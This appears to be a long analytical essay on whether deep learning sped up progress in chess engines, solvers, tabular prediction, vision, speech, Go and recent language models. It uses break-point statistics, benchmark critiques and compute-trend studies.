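DeepMind's AlphaZero is missing from this record because DeepMind never released it for testing. It scored 64 out of 100 against Stockfish in 2017, which corresponds to a lead of 100 Elo points. In January 2020, Stockfish's developers announced version 11, which still had no neural network, and said it was 150 Elo points stronger than the version that had lost to AlphaZero. The match and the developers' tests used different conditions, but a conventional program seems to have closed AlphaZero's lead in about two years.

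### What neural networks did for Stockfish

Stockfish originally evaluated positions by adding up scores for many handwritten chess concepts, which its developers had tuned by playing huge numbers of test games. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* describes the small neural network they added in August 2020. They trained it on search evaluations of millions of positions, so that it could estimate the result of a search without running one. The search method stayed the same.

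In 60,000 fast games, Stockfish with a neural network was 93 Elo points stronger than the version with the handwritten evaluation. In 40,000 longer games with eight processor threads, the lead was 89 points. Stockfish 12, the first full release with a network, was about 130 points stronger than Stockfish 11, according to Doggers's *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*. That gain also includes other improvements made between the two releases.

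Independent lists show a much smaller jump. The volunteers who run the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL) rate old and new programs together on equivalent hardware. The table uses ratings from *Stockfish 15 64-bit 1CPU and 4CPU Gauntlets for CCRL 40/15* (Banks, 2022), the Swedish list and the developers' own tests.

| Record | Points per year before | Gain in 2020 | Points per year after |
|---|---|---|---|
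| CCRL, one processor | 41 (2015–2020) | 42 | 34 (2020–2022) |
| CCRL, four processors | 37 (2015–2020) | 37 | 18 (2020–2022) |
| Swedish list, best program | 26 (2008–2019) | 44 | 4 (2020–2023) |
| Developers' tests | 47 (2016–2020) | About 130 | Up to 42 (2022–2026) |

The last row combines several announcements by Stockfish's developers, who report gains of up to 50 points for version 16, 46 for version 17, 46 for version 18 and 44 for version 19, which came out in September 2026. These are best-case figures, so the true pace is probably below 42 points a year.

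None of the four records shows faster progress after 2020. Version 12 was less than half a year ahead of trend on the one-processor list and about two years ahead in the developers' tests. Neural evaluation therefore seems to have given chess engines a small one-time gain. AlphaGo Zero was perhaps five to ten years ahead of the trend in Go.

### Draws hide progress at the top

The slowdown in the rating lists is at least partly an artefact, because the best chess programs now rarely lose. According to figures in chesskobra's forum thread *ShahChess no. 1 on CCRL?*, by January 2025 Stockfish 17 had drawn 83.9 percent of its 1,524 games on the four-processor list and scored 57.6 percent overall, so it must have lost only about seven. Four of those games were faulty, and Banks acknowledged in the thread that they should not have been in the list.

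A draw counts as half a win, so a program that draws 84 percent of its games and wins the rest scores only 58 percent. The Elo formula converts that score to a lead of 56 points over the program's average opponent. A better program can raise its rating further only by turning some of those draws into wins, and two strong programs that start from an even position give each other few chances to win. Banks says in *Why is CCRL Outdated when it comes to Stockfish?*, a 2024 forum discussion, that this compresses the ratings of the top programs.

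On four processors, Stockfish gained only 3 points between versions 13 and 15. Larry Kaufman, who helped develop the rival program Komodo, said further gains were almost impossible under such conditions and suggested looking for new ways to measure chess strength. By the end of 2023, the top four programs on the Swedish list were within 17 points of each other (Sandin, 2023, *SSDF Rating List 2023-12-31*). The margin of error for second-placed Stockfish 16 was about 50 points.

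One way to reduce draws is to start games from openings that favour White. A stronger program can then win more often as White and hold more draws as Black. Pohl (2026) tests successive versions of Stockfish this way. In 39,000 games, White won 14,231 times and Black only 41 times, but 63 percent of the games still ended in draws.

On Pohl's list, Stockfish rose from 3,811 points in June 2023 to 3,905 in September 2026, or about 30 points a year, and the best development version of November 2026 reached 3,920. CCRL rated Stockfish at about 3,650 that month, barely above the 3,642 it gave version 17 in January 2025. The rating levels on the two lists aren't comparable, but the rates of progress clearly differ.

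The measured improvement depends on the test, even for a single pair of versions. Stockfish 18 was 3 points stronger than Stockfish 17 in a hobbyist's test by SCCT (2026), 29 on Pohl's list and up to 46 according to its developers.

The developers' tests are the best evidence that draws aren't hiding a real acceleration, since they still show sizeable gains but no increase in pace. These tests are also biased, because a program tends to look too strong when tested against its earlier versions. Stockfish's developers put version 14 at least 400 points above version 7, whereas the one-processor CCRL list shows a difference of 253. But this bias also affected the tests before 2020. The developers may have changed their test conditions over the years, so a modest acceleration is still possible.

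Neural networks may have contributed a lot even though the slope stayed steady. Stockfish 14 learned partly from billions of positions evaluated by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, and version 19 used hundreds of billions. Without this help, the handwritten evaluation might have run out of improvements. Progress continued at roughly its old rate, but we can't tell from the record what would have happened without networks.

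### Solvers that have to prove their answers

In integer programming, which looks for the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers, the leading solvers still used conventional methods. A typical solver first ignores the whole-number requirement, which makes the problem much easier. If the answer calls for 2.5 trucks, the solver splits the problem into one case with at most two trucks and another with at least three. It repeats this process and discards any case that can't beat the best valid plan found so far. When no cases are left, it has proved that the best plan it found is optimal.

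A neural network can suggest which quantity to split on next, but it can't replace the proof. Even good suggestions have to save more time than they take to compute, since the solver may need thousands of them.

In *Progress in mathematical programming solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) compared solvers from the start and end of that period. They estimate that better algorithms made integer programming about 50 times faster and better computers made it another 20 times faster, for a total speedup of about 1,000 times. A factor of 50 over two decades means algorithms doubled in speed every three and a half years, much more slowly than the yearly doubling Grace reported for some solvers up to 2013. The average speedup understates progress because it leaves out many problems that the old solvers couldn't finish.

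This comparison has only two end points, so it can't show whether the pace changed around 2012, but it does show that a field can improve enormously without deep learning. SAT solvers, which are programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true, have also improved enormously without it. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving* (2020), Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran modern solvers on 20-year-old computers and 20-year-old solvers on modern ones. They found that better algorithms contributed at least as much as better hardware.

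A SAT solver guesses a value for one variable, works out the consequences, and records a new rule whenever it reaches a contradiction. This loop runs so fast that a large neural network inside it would have to be very accurate to be worth the delay, as in chess.

Deep learning has since also been used to write the solvers. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which language models repeatedly edited the code of solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition and kept the changes that helped. The resulting solvers beat the human-designed winners of the 2025 competition on that year's problems. They still search for solutions in the conventional way and don't need a neural network while they run. Classifying winning solvers by whether they contain a neural network would therefore miss deep learning's contribution.

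One such result can't establish a new rate of progress, but it weakens the case that deep learning can't affect SAT solving. This is because the obstacle was the computation needed to run a network inside the solver, which a network that writes code beforehand avoids.

### Tables of data

Tabular data is data laid out like a spreadsheet, where each row is a case, such as a loan applicant, and each column is a property, such as income or age. The usual task is to predict one missing column. For a long time, the leading methods combined many decision trees, each of which applies a series of simple tests, such as whether income is above a certain level.

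*Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?* (Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux, 2022) compared tree-based models with neural networks on 45 datasets, trying many settings for each. The tree-based models performed better on medium-sized datasets of about 10,000 rows, even before counting their greater speed.

The researchers then altered the data to find out why. When they removed uninformative columns, the gap narrowed, which suggests that irrelevant information hurts networks' performance more than trees'. When they rotated the data, so that each new column was a mix of the old ones, the networks outperformed the trees. Trees benefit when a single column, such as income, is meaningful by itself. They have no such advantage with photographs, because a single pixel means almost nothing on its own.

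Three years later, this conclusion no longer held for small tables. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) trained a network called TabPFN on millions of artificial tables. It takes a new table as input and predicts the missing values without further training. On classification tasks with up to 10,000 rows, it took 2.8 seconds to beat a combination of the strongest older methods tuned for four hours.

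*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that its organisers keep updating, found that pretrained networks like TabPFN did best on small datasets. Other networks had caught up with trees when given enough tuning time and allowed to combine several models, though trees remained strong competitors. Deep learning has thus taken over part of this field, about a decade later than in image recognition. It is hard to say whether the long-run trend also bent, because these benchmarks compare methods at one time instead of following the best result over many years.

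### When the old method wasn't really trying

A benchmark record can also appear to bend when little has changed. Suppose an old recommendation method puts a suitable product in its top suggestions for 20 percent of customers with default settings, and for 26 percent after careful tuning. Nobody has published the second figure. Over three years, three teams introduce neural methods that score 22, 24 and 26 percent. Each team tunes its own method carefully but compares it with the old method's score of 20 percent. The published record rises by two points a year, although the best available method hasn't improved.

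Something similar happened in research on recommendations. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, examined 18 neural methods from leading conferences and could reproduce only 7 with reasonable effort. Simple older methods, such as recommending what similar customers had chosen, often beat 6 of those 7 when properly tuned. The seventh clearly beat the simple methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

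In document retrieval, the lack of an upward trend predates the field's use of neural networks. *Improvements That Don't Add Up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) found no upward trend in search quality over a decade of papers reporting improvements, largely because the papers used weak baselines. *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2019) again found no upward trend in the neural era on a standard collection of news articles, where the best reported result was about ten years old. Only one of the five neural methods it added to a strong older system produced a significant improvement.

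Deep learning papers can also exaggerate progress over earlier deep learning work, as happened in metric learning, where a program learns to judge how similar two pictures are. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, retested more than a decade of training methods with the same network and the same amount of tuning. Papers had reported large, steady gains over the classic methods, but under equal conditions most methods performed about the same. Some of the reported gains came from using a newer network, and others from choosing settings by their results on the test data.

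Weak baselines are less of a concern for ImageNet and the official speech and translation contests, because a contest gives supporters of an older method a reason to tune it. The teams that lost to AlexNet, for example, were specialists who had spent years improving their own methods. In an ordinary paper, the only person tuning the older method may be someone who hopes to beat it.

### Verdicts that came too soon

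Constantin concluded in 2017 that deep learning had not improved performance on language tasks faster than the existing trend. Pretrained networks changed language understanding a year later. The same test of recognising paraphrases appears in both periods, so the results can be compared. Matrix factorisation reached an F1 score of 85.9 in 2013, and BERT reached 89.3 in 2018. F1 combines the share of real paraphrases a program finds with the share of its positive answers that are right. BERT ended the older methods' lead, but a gain of 3.4 points in five years is too small to prove that the curve bent.

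Document retrieval changed just as quickly. Jimmy Lin, one of the researchers behind the critical 2019 study, withdrew much of the criticism later that year in *The Neural Hype, Justified!*, after methods based on BERT produced real improvements. The critical study had described the earlier neural methods correctly, but it could not show how later ones would perform.

Someone judging neural translation in mid-2015 would have made the same mistake. It was then 3.1 BLEU points behind the best older system on Edinburgh's fixed test, and a year later it was ahead. In chess, the deep learning program Giraffe was far behind the leaders in 2015, and five years later neural evaluation took over.

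These cases suggest checking any claim that a trend continued unchanged through deep learning by asking whether neural methods had become competitive by the time the record ended. If they hadn't, the record describes the older methods, and its steady slope can't show the effect of replacing them. Chess passes this check because it has six years of results with neural evaluation, but neural methods were not yet competitive on tabular data in 2022.

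### What do the steady fields have in common?

Chess and the solvers both have a mature search method and an exact goal, such as checkmate or a plan that satisfies the constraints. Neither requires a program to interpret sounds or pictures. But Go also has an exact goal and no perceptual input, and its performance trend bent sharply. Tabular prediction has no search and often no exact answer, yet the older methods led there for a decade.

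Heavy investment may also explain why these trends stayed the same, which would fit Christiano's argument that AlphaGo gained so much because few people had worked on Go before. Chess had commercial programs for decades, and Stockfish's volunteers could play 60,000 games to test one change. Integer programming has paying customers in industry. However, speech recognition had government funding and large company laboratories, and deep learning still made a great difference there, so investment may make jumps smaller but doesn't seem to prevent them.

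A better candidate explanation is that trends stayed the same where people already had a good description of the problem. Chess programmers could write down much of what makes a position strong, the columns of a table are meaningful before any learning, and a logical formula is a complete statement of its problem. Go programmers had no comparable formula for evaluating positions, and hand-designed descriptions of images and sounds left out a great deal. Deep networks could add the most where they replaced a poor description with a learned one.

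This explanation fits the cases here, but it was made after the fact and rests on only a few fields. Chess may also be a misleading example because researchers study it for its unusually long and consistent record. A commenter on *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* argues that "an unusually long history implies unusually slow progress". If one breakthrough had solved chess, researchers would not have four decades of ratings to plot.

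## Can statistics tell a jump from a steeper slope?

The conclusions about speech, images, translation and Go came from comparing average yearly rates of improvement before and after deep learning took over each field. Such a comparison doesn't show how often a difference of that size would arise by chance. A standard statistical model for this kind of problem is the interrupted time series, which health researchers use, for example, to judge whether a new law changed the trend in road deaths.

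### A line with a break in it

The model describes the score y in year t as

y = a + b·t + c·D + d·(t − T)·D + e

T is the first year of the new method, and D equals 0 before T and 1 from T onward.

- a is the level at the start of the series.
- b is the prior rate, the yearly change under the old method.
- c is the level shift, the gap in year T between the new line and the old line extended.
- d is the change in slope, so the new yearly rate is b + d.
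- e is the error, meaning whatever the lines fail to explain in a given year.

If c and d are both zero, the old trend continued. If only c is nonzero, the level shifted but the slope stayed the same, and if only d is nonzero, the slope changed without a jump. Modeling a restart after a stall requires a second break, at the start of the stall.

### Testing for a break

The Chow test suits a break date that the researcher knows in advance. The researcher fits one straight line to the whole series, then separate lines before and after T, and adds up the squared errors each time. As *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (2026) points out, splitting a series can never make the fit worse, so the improvement has to be larger than luck would produce. The test statistic is

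F = [(S₁ − S₂) / 2] / [S₂ / (n − 4)]

where S₁ is the sum of squared errors with one line, S₂ is the sum with two, and n is the number of points. The 2 counts the extra coefficients, c and d. The p-value is the probability of getting an F at least this large if there was no break, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

This p-value is only valid if the researcher didn't use the scores to choose T. Someone who looks at the graph first will pick the date where the break seems largest. With twenty independent tests at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the actual chance is lower, but it is still well above 5 percent.

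Donald Andrews's test corrects for the search. It calculates F at every candidate date and compares the largest value with the largest values expected from series without breaks. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a study of how well AI models design experiments, used this method to scan for breaks. One of its measures had a largest F of 7.2 and a p-value of 0.12. With the 17 models in the trend, the same F at a date fixed in advance would have had a p-value below 0.01.

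Such scans skip dates near either end of a series, where one of the lines would have too few points. *Detecting Structural Changes in High-Dimensional Multivariate Regression Models* (2026) notes that skipping more dates makes the results more stable but changes near the ends harder to detect. A recent break can therefore take years to confirm. The same paper explains that a scan for one break can miss real changes when there are several, because a single line may span two different periods.

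Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed a method for finding several breaks. *The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity* (2026) applied it to patents and found that AI patenting changed pace around 2010–2011 in most technology classes. Those dates are close to the arrival of deep learning, but the paper matched the breaks to milestones only after finding them, and a busy field has a milestone near almost any date.

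Testing placebo dates, when no milestone occurred, gives some protection against false breaks. *Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026) tested each month of 2022 for a break in data on AI innovation and the public's response, comparing four months that contained AI milestones with eight that didn't. The strongest break was in February, which had no milestone, and the month of ChatGPT's launch ranked 11th of 12 by break strength.

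Even a valid rejection of a single straight line doesn't prove there was a break. The temperature paper shows that, given enough data, the test will also reject the line when the true trend is a smooth curve. A field that sped up gradually over a decade could therefore look like one that changed abruptly.

### Why benchmark records are awkward data

The standard versions of these tests assume that errors in different years are unrelated. In a series of record scores, a lucky score stands until someone beats it, so one year's error carries over into the next. Ten yearly records therefore contain less information than ten independent measurements, and the standard tests overstate the evidence.

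Records also depend on how many people compete. Suppose the log errors (base 2) of contest entries follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the number of entries grows from 5 to 25, the best one will on average make about 10 percent fewer errors, even though the typical entry is no better. That is slightly more than the ImageNet winners' improvement in 2011. A fashionable method attracts more entrants, which can itself make records improve faster.

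Researchers seldom publish results that fall short of the record, so it is hard to tell a year of failed attempts from a year in which nobody tried. Organisers also retire benchmarks once programs have nearly solved them, as they did with ImageNet's classification contest after 2017. Faster progress after a break therefore ends the series sooner and leaves fewer points for measuring the new slope.

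### ImageNet as a worked example

On log error, the 2010 and 2011 winners give an old slope of −0.13 a year. Extending it by a year predicts an error rate of 23.6 percent for 2012, compared with AlexNet's 16.4 percent. The full model, with T set to 2012 and a straight line through the six later winners, gives these estimates:

| Coefficient | Estimate | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Old slope, b | −0.13 | Errors fall by 9% a year |
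| Level shift, c | −0.56 | 32% fewer errors in 2012 than the old line predicts |
| Slope change, d | −0.47 | The new slope is −0.60, so errors fall by 34% a year |

The apparently substantial level shift depends on when the new slope is assumed to begin. If it began immediately after the 2011 contest, the shift shrinks to −0.09, or 6 percent fewer errors. AlexNet's gain of 0.65 was close to a typical year's progress at the later pace. The 2012 result is therefore better described as the first year of a steeper trend than as a separate jump that came before it.

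The Chow test, however, shows no significant break (F = 1.3, p = 0.37). A single straight line through all eight winners, with errors falling by a third every year, explains 98 percent of the variation in log error. Of the five possible break dates, the best-fitting is between 2014 and 2015, just before progress slowed, rather than 2012. Its p-value is 0.19 before any correction for testing several dates.

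This happens because a line fits any two points exactly, so the old slope has no uncertainty estimate of its own. The estimate has to come from the later years, when the winners typically missed their line by about 0.2. If the early results were equally erratic, the 95 percent confidence interval for the old trend would run from errors nearly halving every year to errors rising by about 60 percent a year. The change in slope would have been statistically significant only if errors had halved every year after 2012. The test had almost no power, so its result is not evidence that the old trend continued.

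A different definition of noise reverses the result. If the choice of test photographs were the only source of error, the organisers' confidence intervals would fix the old slope to within about 0.04, and the change would be far larger than the error. The winners certainly improved faster after 2012 than they had in 2011, but two contests can't show whether 2011 was a typical year for the older methods.

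### Do longer records help?

Cambridge University's results on the Switchboard telephone calls give one more estimate of the early pace. Log error fell by 0.12 a year from 2000 to 2002, but with only three data points, the 95 percent interval runs from errors falling by 25 percent a year to errors rising by 13 percent. The pace after 2011, a fall of 13 to 17 percent a year, is well inside that interval.

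Including the 2011 record makes the old slope much flatter, between −0.02 and −0.04, and the later speed-up much more striking. But this treats a period of steady progress and a nine-year plateau as one trend. Modelling them separately requires three lines, which means estimating six coefficients and two break dates from only about a dozen results.

In Go, the server CGOS provides many more games, but it was offline during the years when the break occurred. It returned with a time limit of 15 minutes instead of 20, so ratings from before and after the gap aren't strictly comparable. Yamashita's graph offers a useful control. Faster computers or changes to the server should have affected ratings on both the full-size board and the 9 by 9 board, but ratings on the 9 by 9 board hardly improved. The control is imperfect because programs may already have been close to perfect play on the smaller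 board.

### Better ways to use sparse records

One alternative is to model progress as a random walk with drift, as *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2016) does for the costs of many technologies. Each year's log value is the previous year's plus an average change (the drift) and a random shock. The shocks are permanent, which suits records better than assuming that each year's error disappears the next year.

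The model also shows how large a surprise is normal. If yearly shocks have a standard deviation of s, and a forecaster estimates the drift from m yearly changes, the typical forecast error after τ years is

s · √(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from the accumulating shocks and the second from the uncertain drift. ImageNet had only one yearly change before 2012, so m was 1. Yearly gains in log error from 2013 to 2017 had a standard deviation of 0.27. If earlier gains had varied as much, a typical one-year forecast would have been off by 0.38. AlexNet beat the forecast by 0.53, or 1.4 times the typical error, which is unusual but not extraordinary.

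That calculation probably overstates how likely a jump like AlexNet's was under the old trend. If yearly gains averaged 0.13 with a standard deviation of 0.27, the winning score would get worse in about a third of all years. The older methods probably progressed more evenly, which would make AlexNet more surprising, but nobody can tell how much more from one yearly change.

Comparing all the entrants instead of only the winners shows that AlexNet was clearly far better than its rivals in 2012. Its log error was almost ten standard deviations below the average of the four teams that used older methods, from Tokyo, Oxford, XRCE and Amsterdam. The extra entries help little in estimating the old slope, however, because entries in the same contest face the same test and draw on the same published ideas, so even a hundred entries from two contests cover only two points in time.

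Pooling fields adds independent information. Researchers can align each field's record on the date deep learning took over and compare the pace of progress before and after. The ratio of the later pace to the earlier one is about 2 for speech (leaving out the plateau), 4.5 for ImageNet, 2.4 for English-to-German translation on Edinburgh's fixed test, 5 for Go and 0.8 for chess. The geometric mean is about 2.4, with a 95 percent interval from 1 to 6, so the five fields together only just suggest a general speed-up. The interval doesn't account for the uncertainty in each ratio or for the fact that most of these fields are famous for their breakthroughs. Adding fields chosen before anyone looks at their curves would help more than refining the test for a single field.

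### Has progress sped up since 2024?

Recent language models provide denser data, and several groups have searched it for a change in slope. Epoch AI first examined 17 models that set records on its Capabilities Index between December 2021 and December 2025. It tried 5,000 break dates and required the two lines to meet, so the fit could not show a jump. The best-fitting date was 8 April 2024, when the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The 90 percent interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, which is too wide to identify a particular cause.

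Epoch AI reported an evidence ratio of 13.5 in favour of the break, using a criterion that penalises extra coefficients. The usual correction for small samples lowers the ratio to about 4. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also found a break in April 2024, when progress sped up 1.95-fold, just under its twofold threshold for declaring an acceleration. The agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the index is built on that paper's method.

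For the April 2026 report *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI fitted eight shapes, including jumps and smooth curves, to the early part of each record and checked how well they predicted the rest. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best on three of the four metrics, but several smoothly accelerating curves also did well. On the fourth, the coding test WeirdML, a single straight line did best. This may be because WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, but it also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

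The newest fit uses data from 1 September 2026. When the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, Epoch AI's line for them was 4.7 points above the line for other models, or about nine months of progress at the old pace. By June 2026, the reasoning line was about 18 points above an extension of the old line. Roughly a quarter of that lead came from the initial jump and the rest from the steeper slope.

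As with AlexNet, the first result proved little by itself. The first reasoning model to set a record scored 136.6, within the old trend's 90 percent prediction interval of about 127 to 138. Three months later, OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7, above the interval's upper limit, which was then about 139.

The separate lines also don't show a bend among the models without reasoning. Their record rose by only 0.3 points between March 2023 and February 2024, then by 11.1 points in the following year. Some of the acceleration therefore seems to have started before reasoning models appeared, which fits the April 2024 break date better than a sudden change in September.

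### How firm is the time horizon trend?

METR, a research nonprofit, measures AI models by their time horizon, which is how long a human would need for the software tasks that a model can complete half the time. From 2019 to 2025, the record doubled about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) shows faster growth in recent years, but the rate depends on the tasks used.

| Period | Doubling time, old tasks (days) | Doubling time, new tasks (days) |
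|---|---|---|
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

Both sets of tasks suggest a speed-up. But the two periods overlap, so comparing them is not a formal test for a break.

The time-horizon scale could account for some of the acceleration. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. On METR's new tasks, GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of an hour in February 2025. The longest horizon therefore passed through the easy range at about the time the trend appeared to steepen. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

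Other choices affect individual models' horizons more than the trend. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) found that reasonable alternative curves lower recent horizons by up to 35 percent. Dropping the publicly available tasks cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) added the uncertainty in human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The analysis could not test whether more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, a possible source of bias.

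The same data have also supported the opposite forecast. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's results and put its midpoint, after which growth slows, at 6 June 2025. The best models then had horizons of one and a half to two hours, and such a curve levels off at twice its midpoint height, which implies a ceiling of about three or four hours. Claude Opus 4.6 passed that ceiling in February 2026, the month the paper appeared. The forecast failed even though the S-curve had fitted the existing data far more closely than METR's exponential.

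METR's tasks are now too easy to show whether the trend continues. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable and its list is not a complete record of the most capable models. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

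Jaffe and Sherburn avoided a low ceiling by designing eight research tasks on which models could far exceed human experts. Whether a break appears still depends on which of two measures is used, even though they calculated both from the same runs. The first compares how much computing time a model and the best human expert need for their experiments to reach the same score. On this measure, the scan found a clear break in December 2025, with a largest F of 26.5, and the leading models' advantage went from doubling every 14 months to doubling every 3. The second measure, which had the F of 7.2, compares final scores regardless of computing time. On this measure, the advantage doubled about every 15 months throughout, with no significant break.

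## How much of the change came from computing power, data and effort?

Speech, image recognition, translation and Go all progressed faster once deep learning became the main method, but researchers were also spending far more on computers, data and staff. Deep learning may have been a better method, which would have sped up progress even on a fixed budget. Alternatively, computers had been improving all along, and deep learning may have let fields like speech and vision start benefiting from those improvements.

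### How fast did training compute grow?

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a system. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, estimated it for 123 milestone systems published since 1952. Before 2010, training compute doubled every 21.3 months, or grew about 1.5-fold a year. This was close to the pace of Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. From 2010, training compute doubled every 5.7 months, or grew more than fourfold a year. In late 2015, starting with AlphaGo, some companies also began training systems that used 10 to 100 times more compute than others of their time.

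Sevilla and colleagues chose 2010 as the break based on the history of the field rather than a statistical search. Some neural networks had been as large as AlexNet since the early 2000s, and by 2010 some were as deep. Speech researchers were also changing their minds about them between 2009 and 2012. Moving the break to 2012 barely changes the result, giving doubling times of 19.6 months before and 5.7 months after. Only 19 of the systems date from before 2010, too few to determine the year of the change.

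Earlier estimates of how fast training compute grew differ widely. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018) found that after AlexNet it grew roughly tenfold a year, doubling about every 3.4 months. Lyzhov found a doubling time of more than two years between 2018 and 2020. Sevilla and colleagues think both analyses mixed ordinary systems with the few, appearing from 2015, that used far more compute. Using only systems from AlexNet to AlphaZero, they get a doubling time of 3.7 months. CSET's *AI and Compute* describes the 3.4-month trend as continuing more or less uninterrupted up to the language model GPT-3. That is hard to reconcile with Lyzhov's finding that GPT-3, in 2020, took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. On a 3.4-month trend, it would have taken hundreds of times as much.

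The compute used in the largest training runs grew about 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Better chips explain little of this growth, since Moore's law implies only an eightfold increase over six years. OpenAI attributes most of the growth to researchers who found ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. The spending made sense only if the extra compute improved the results, so the rise in compute was partly a consequence of deep learning.

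### Why the older systems had less use for it

Slides by LeCun (2013) show the same three-stage design in speech recognisers up to 2011 and object recognisers from 2006 to 2012. Fixed formulas first turned the sound or picture into a list of features. A middle stage summarised those features without using labels, for example by sorting them into clusters. Only the last stage, the classifier, learned from labelled examples. More compute could improve the later stages, but the hand-designed features stayed the same. A deep network adjusts all its stages to the task, so a longer training run or a larger dataset can improve far more of the system.

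Users of older methods could buy the same hardware. Sevilla and colleagues note that researchers had trained support vector machines on graphics processors by 2008. AlexNet's competitors in 2012 could also use graphics processors, but their methods gave them less reason to.

LeCun's 2013 email about AlexNet, which Grace reproduces, fits the hardware explanation. LeCun calls the method "relatively well established" and credits the win to a fast program for graphics processors, a large dataset and months of trying out tricks. He says the computation the method needs grows more slowly than the dataset, and calls the result a success of "big data".

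LeCun had pioneered these networks, so he had a reason to stress how old the method was. Fast chips also can't fully explain the change, because researchers had been training convolutional networks on graphics processors since at least 2006. Better techniques mattered too. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) describes an experiment in which Andrej Karpathy added modern techniques to a network that LeCun and colleagues had published in 1989. They cut its error rate by more than half without extra data or compute. AlexNet already used two of these techniques: dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and a simpler formula for each artificial neuron's output.

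### What does ten times more computing power buy?

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected records of performance and computing power in five fields and fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power.

| Field | Observations | Gain from ten times more computing power | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
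| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Temperature forecasts, three days ahead | 22 | Error lower by 0.33°F | 94% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| Offshore oil drilling by BP | 33 | Success rate higher by 43 percentage points | 85% |

The drilling figure adjusts for wells getting harder to find each year. In chess, computing power grew by 38 percent a year. By this estimate, that growth accounts for about 34 of the 38 Elo points programs gained each year.

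The last column probably exaggerates the role of hardware. Algorithms improved over the same decades, and fitting a line to computing power alone counts anything else that rose steadily as an effect of hardware. Thompson and colleagues defend a causal reading by pointing to engineers' experiments, such as running a weather model for longer to see whether the forecast improves. They also checked whether changes in computing power went together with changes in performance. The estimate held up fairly well in Go, at 209 points, but fell to 93 points in chess. Changes in computing power explained only 3 percent of the variation in chess, and the link was not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

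Other evidence suggests that software did more for chess than the 12 percent left over. Thompson and colleagues cite a test indicating that a modern chess program would have reached Garry Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 computer. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat him a few years later, had far more computing power. Erdil and Besiroglu cite another analysis, which found that hardware contributed about twice as much to chess as software did.

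The Go estimate of 246 points per tenfold increase in computing power is also plausible, because it lies between the results of tests that kept the program fixed. DeepMind's tests of AlphaGo on increasingly large machines imply about 180 points, and the tests of older programs that Grace cites imply about 330. At 246 points, Crazy Stone would have needed roughly ten trillion times more computing power to close its 3,256-point gap to AlphaGo Zero. If half of the points that rest on games between DeepMind's own programs are an artefact, it would still have needed about 20 billion times more.

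Faster computers running the old kind of program could not have bent the Go curve that sharply. But this calculation includes only the computing power used during a game, and DeepMind also used a great deal to train the networks. Deep learning gave Go programmers a new way to use computing power, which is part of the hardware explanation.

### Efficiency studies start with AlexNet

Another way to separate methods from hardware is to measure how much compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) retrained AlexNet, reaching 79.1 percent top-5 accuracy, and counted the operations needed to train later networks to the same level. That number fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, while Moore's law would have made the same training about 11 times cheaper. In translation, the Transformer matched a neural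 system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute.

These figures measure progress within deep learning. Hernandez and Brown acknowledge that because the comparison begins with AlexNet, it leaves out AlexNet's own lead over hand-designed systems. Including that lead would require scaling up an older system until it matched AlexNet, which might be impractical. They suggest that new capabilities like AlexNet's might be worth a factor of 100 or more, but this is a guess.

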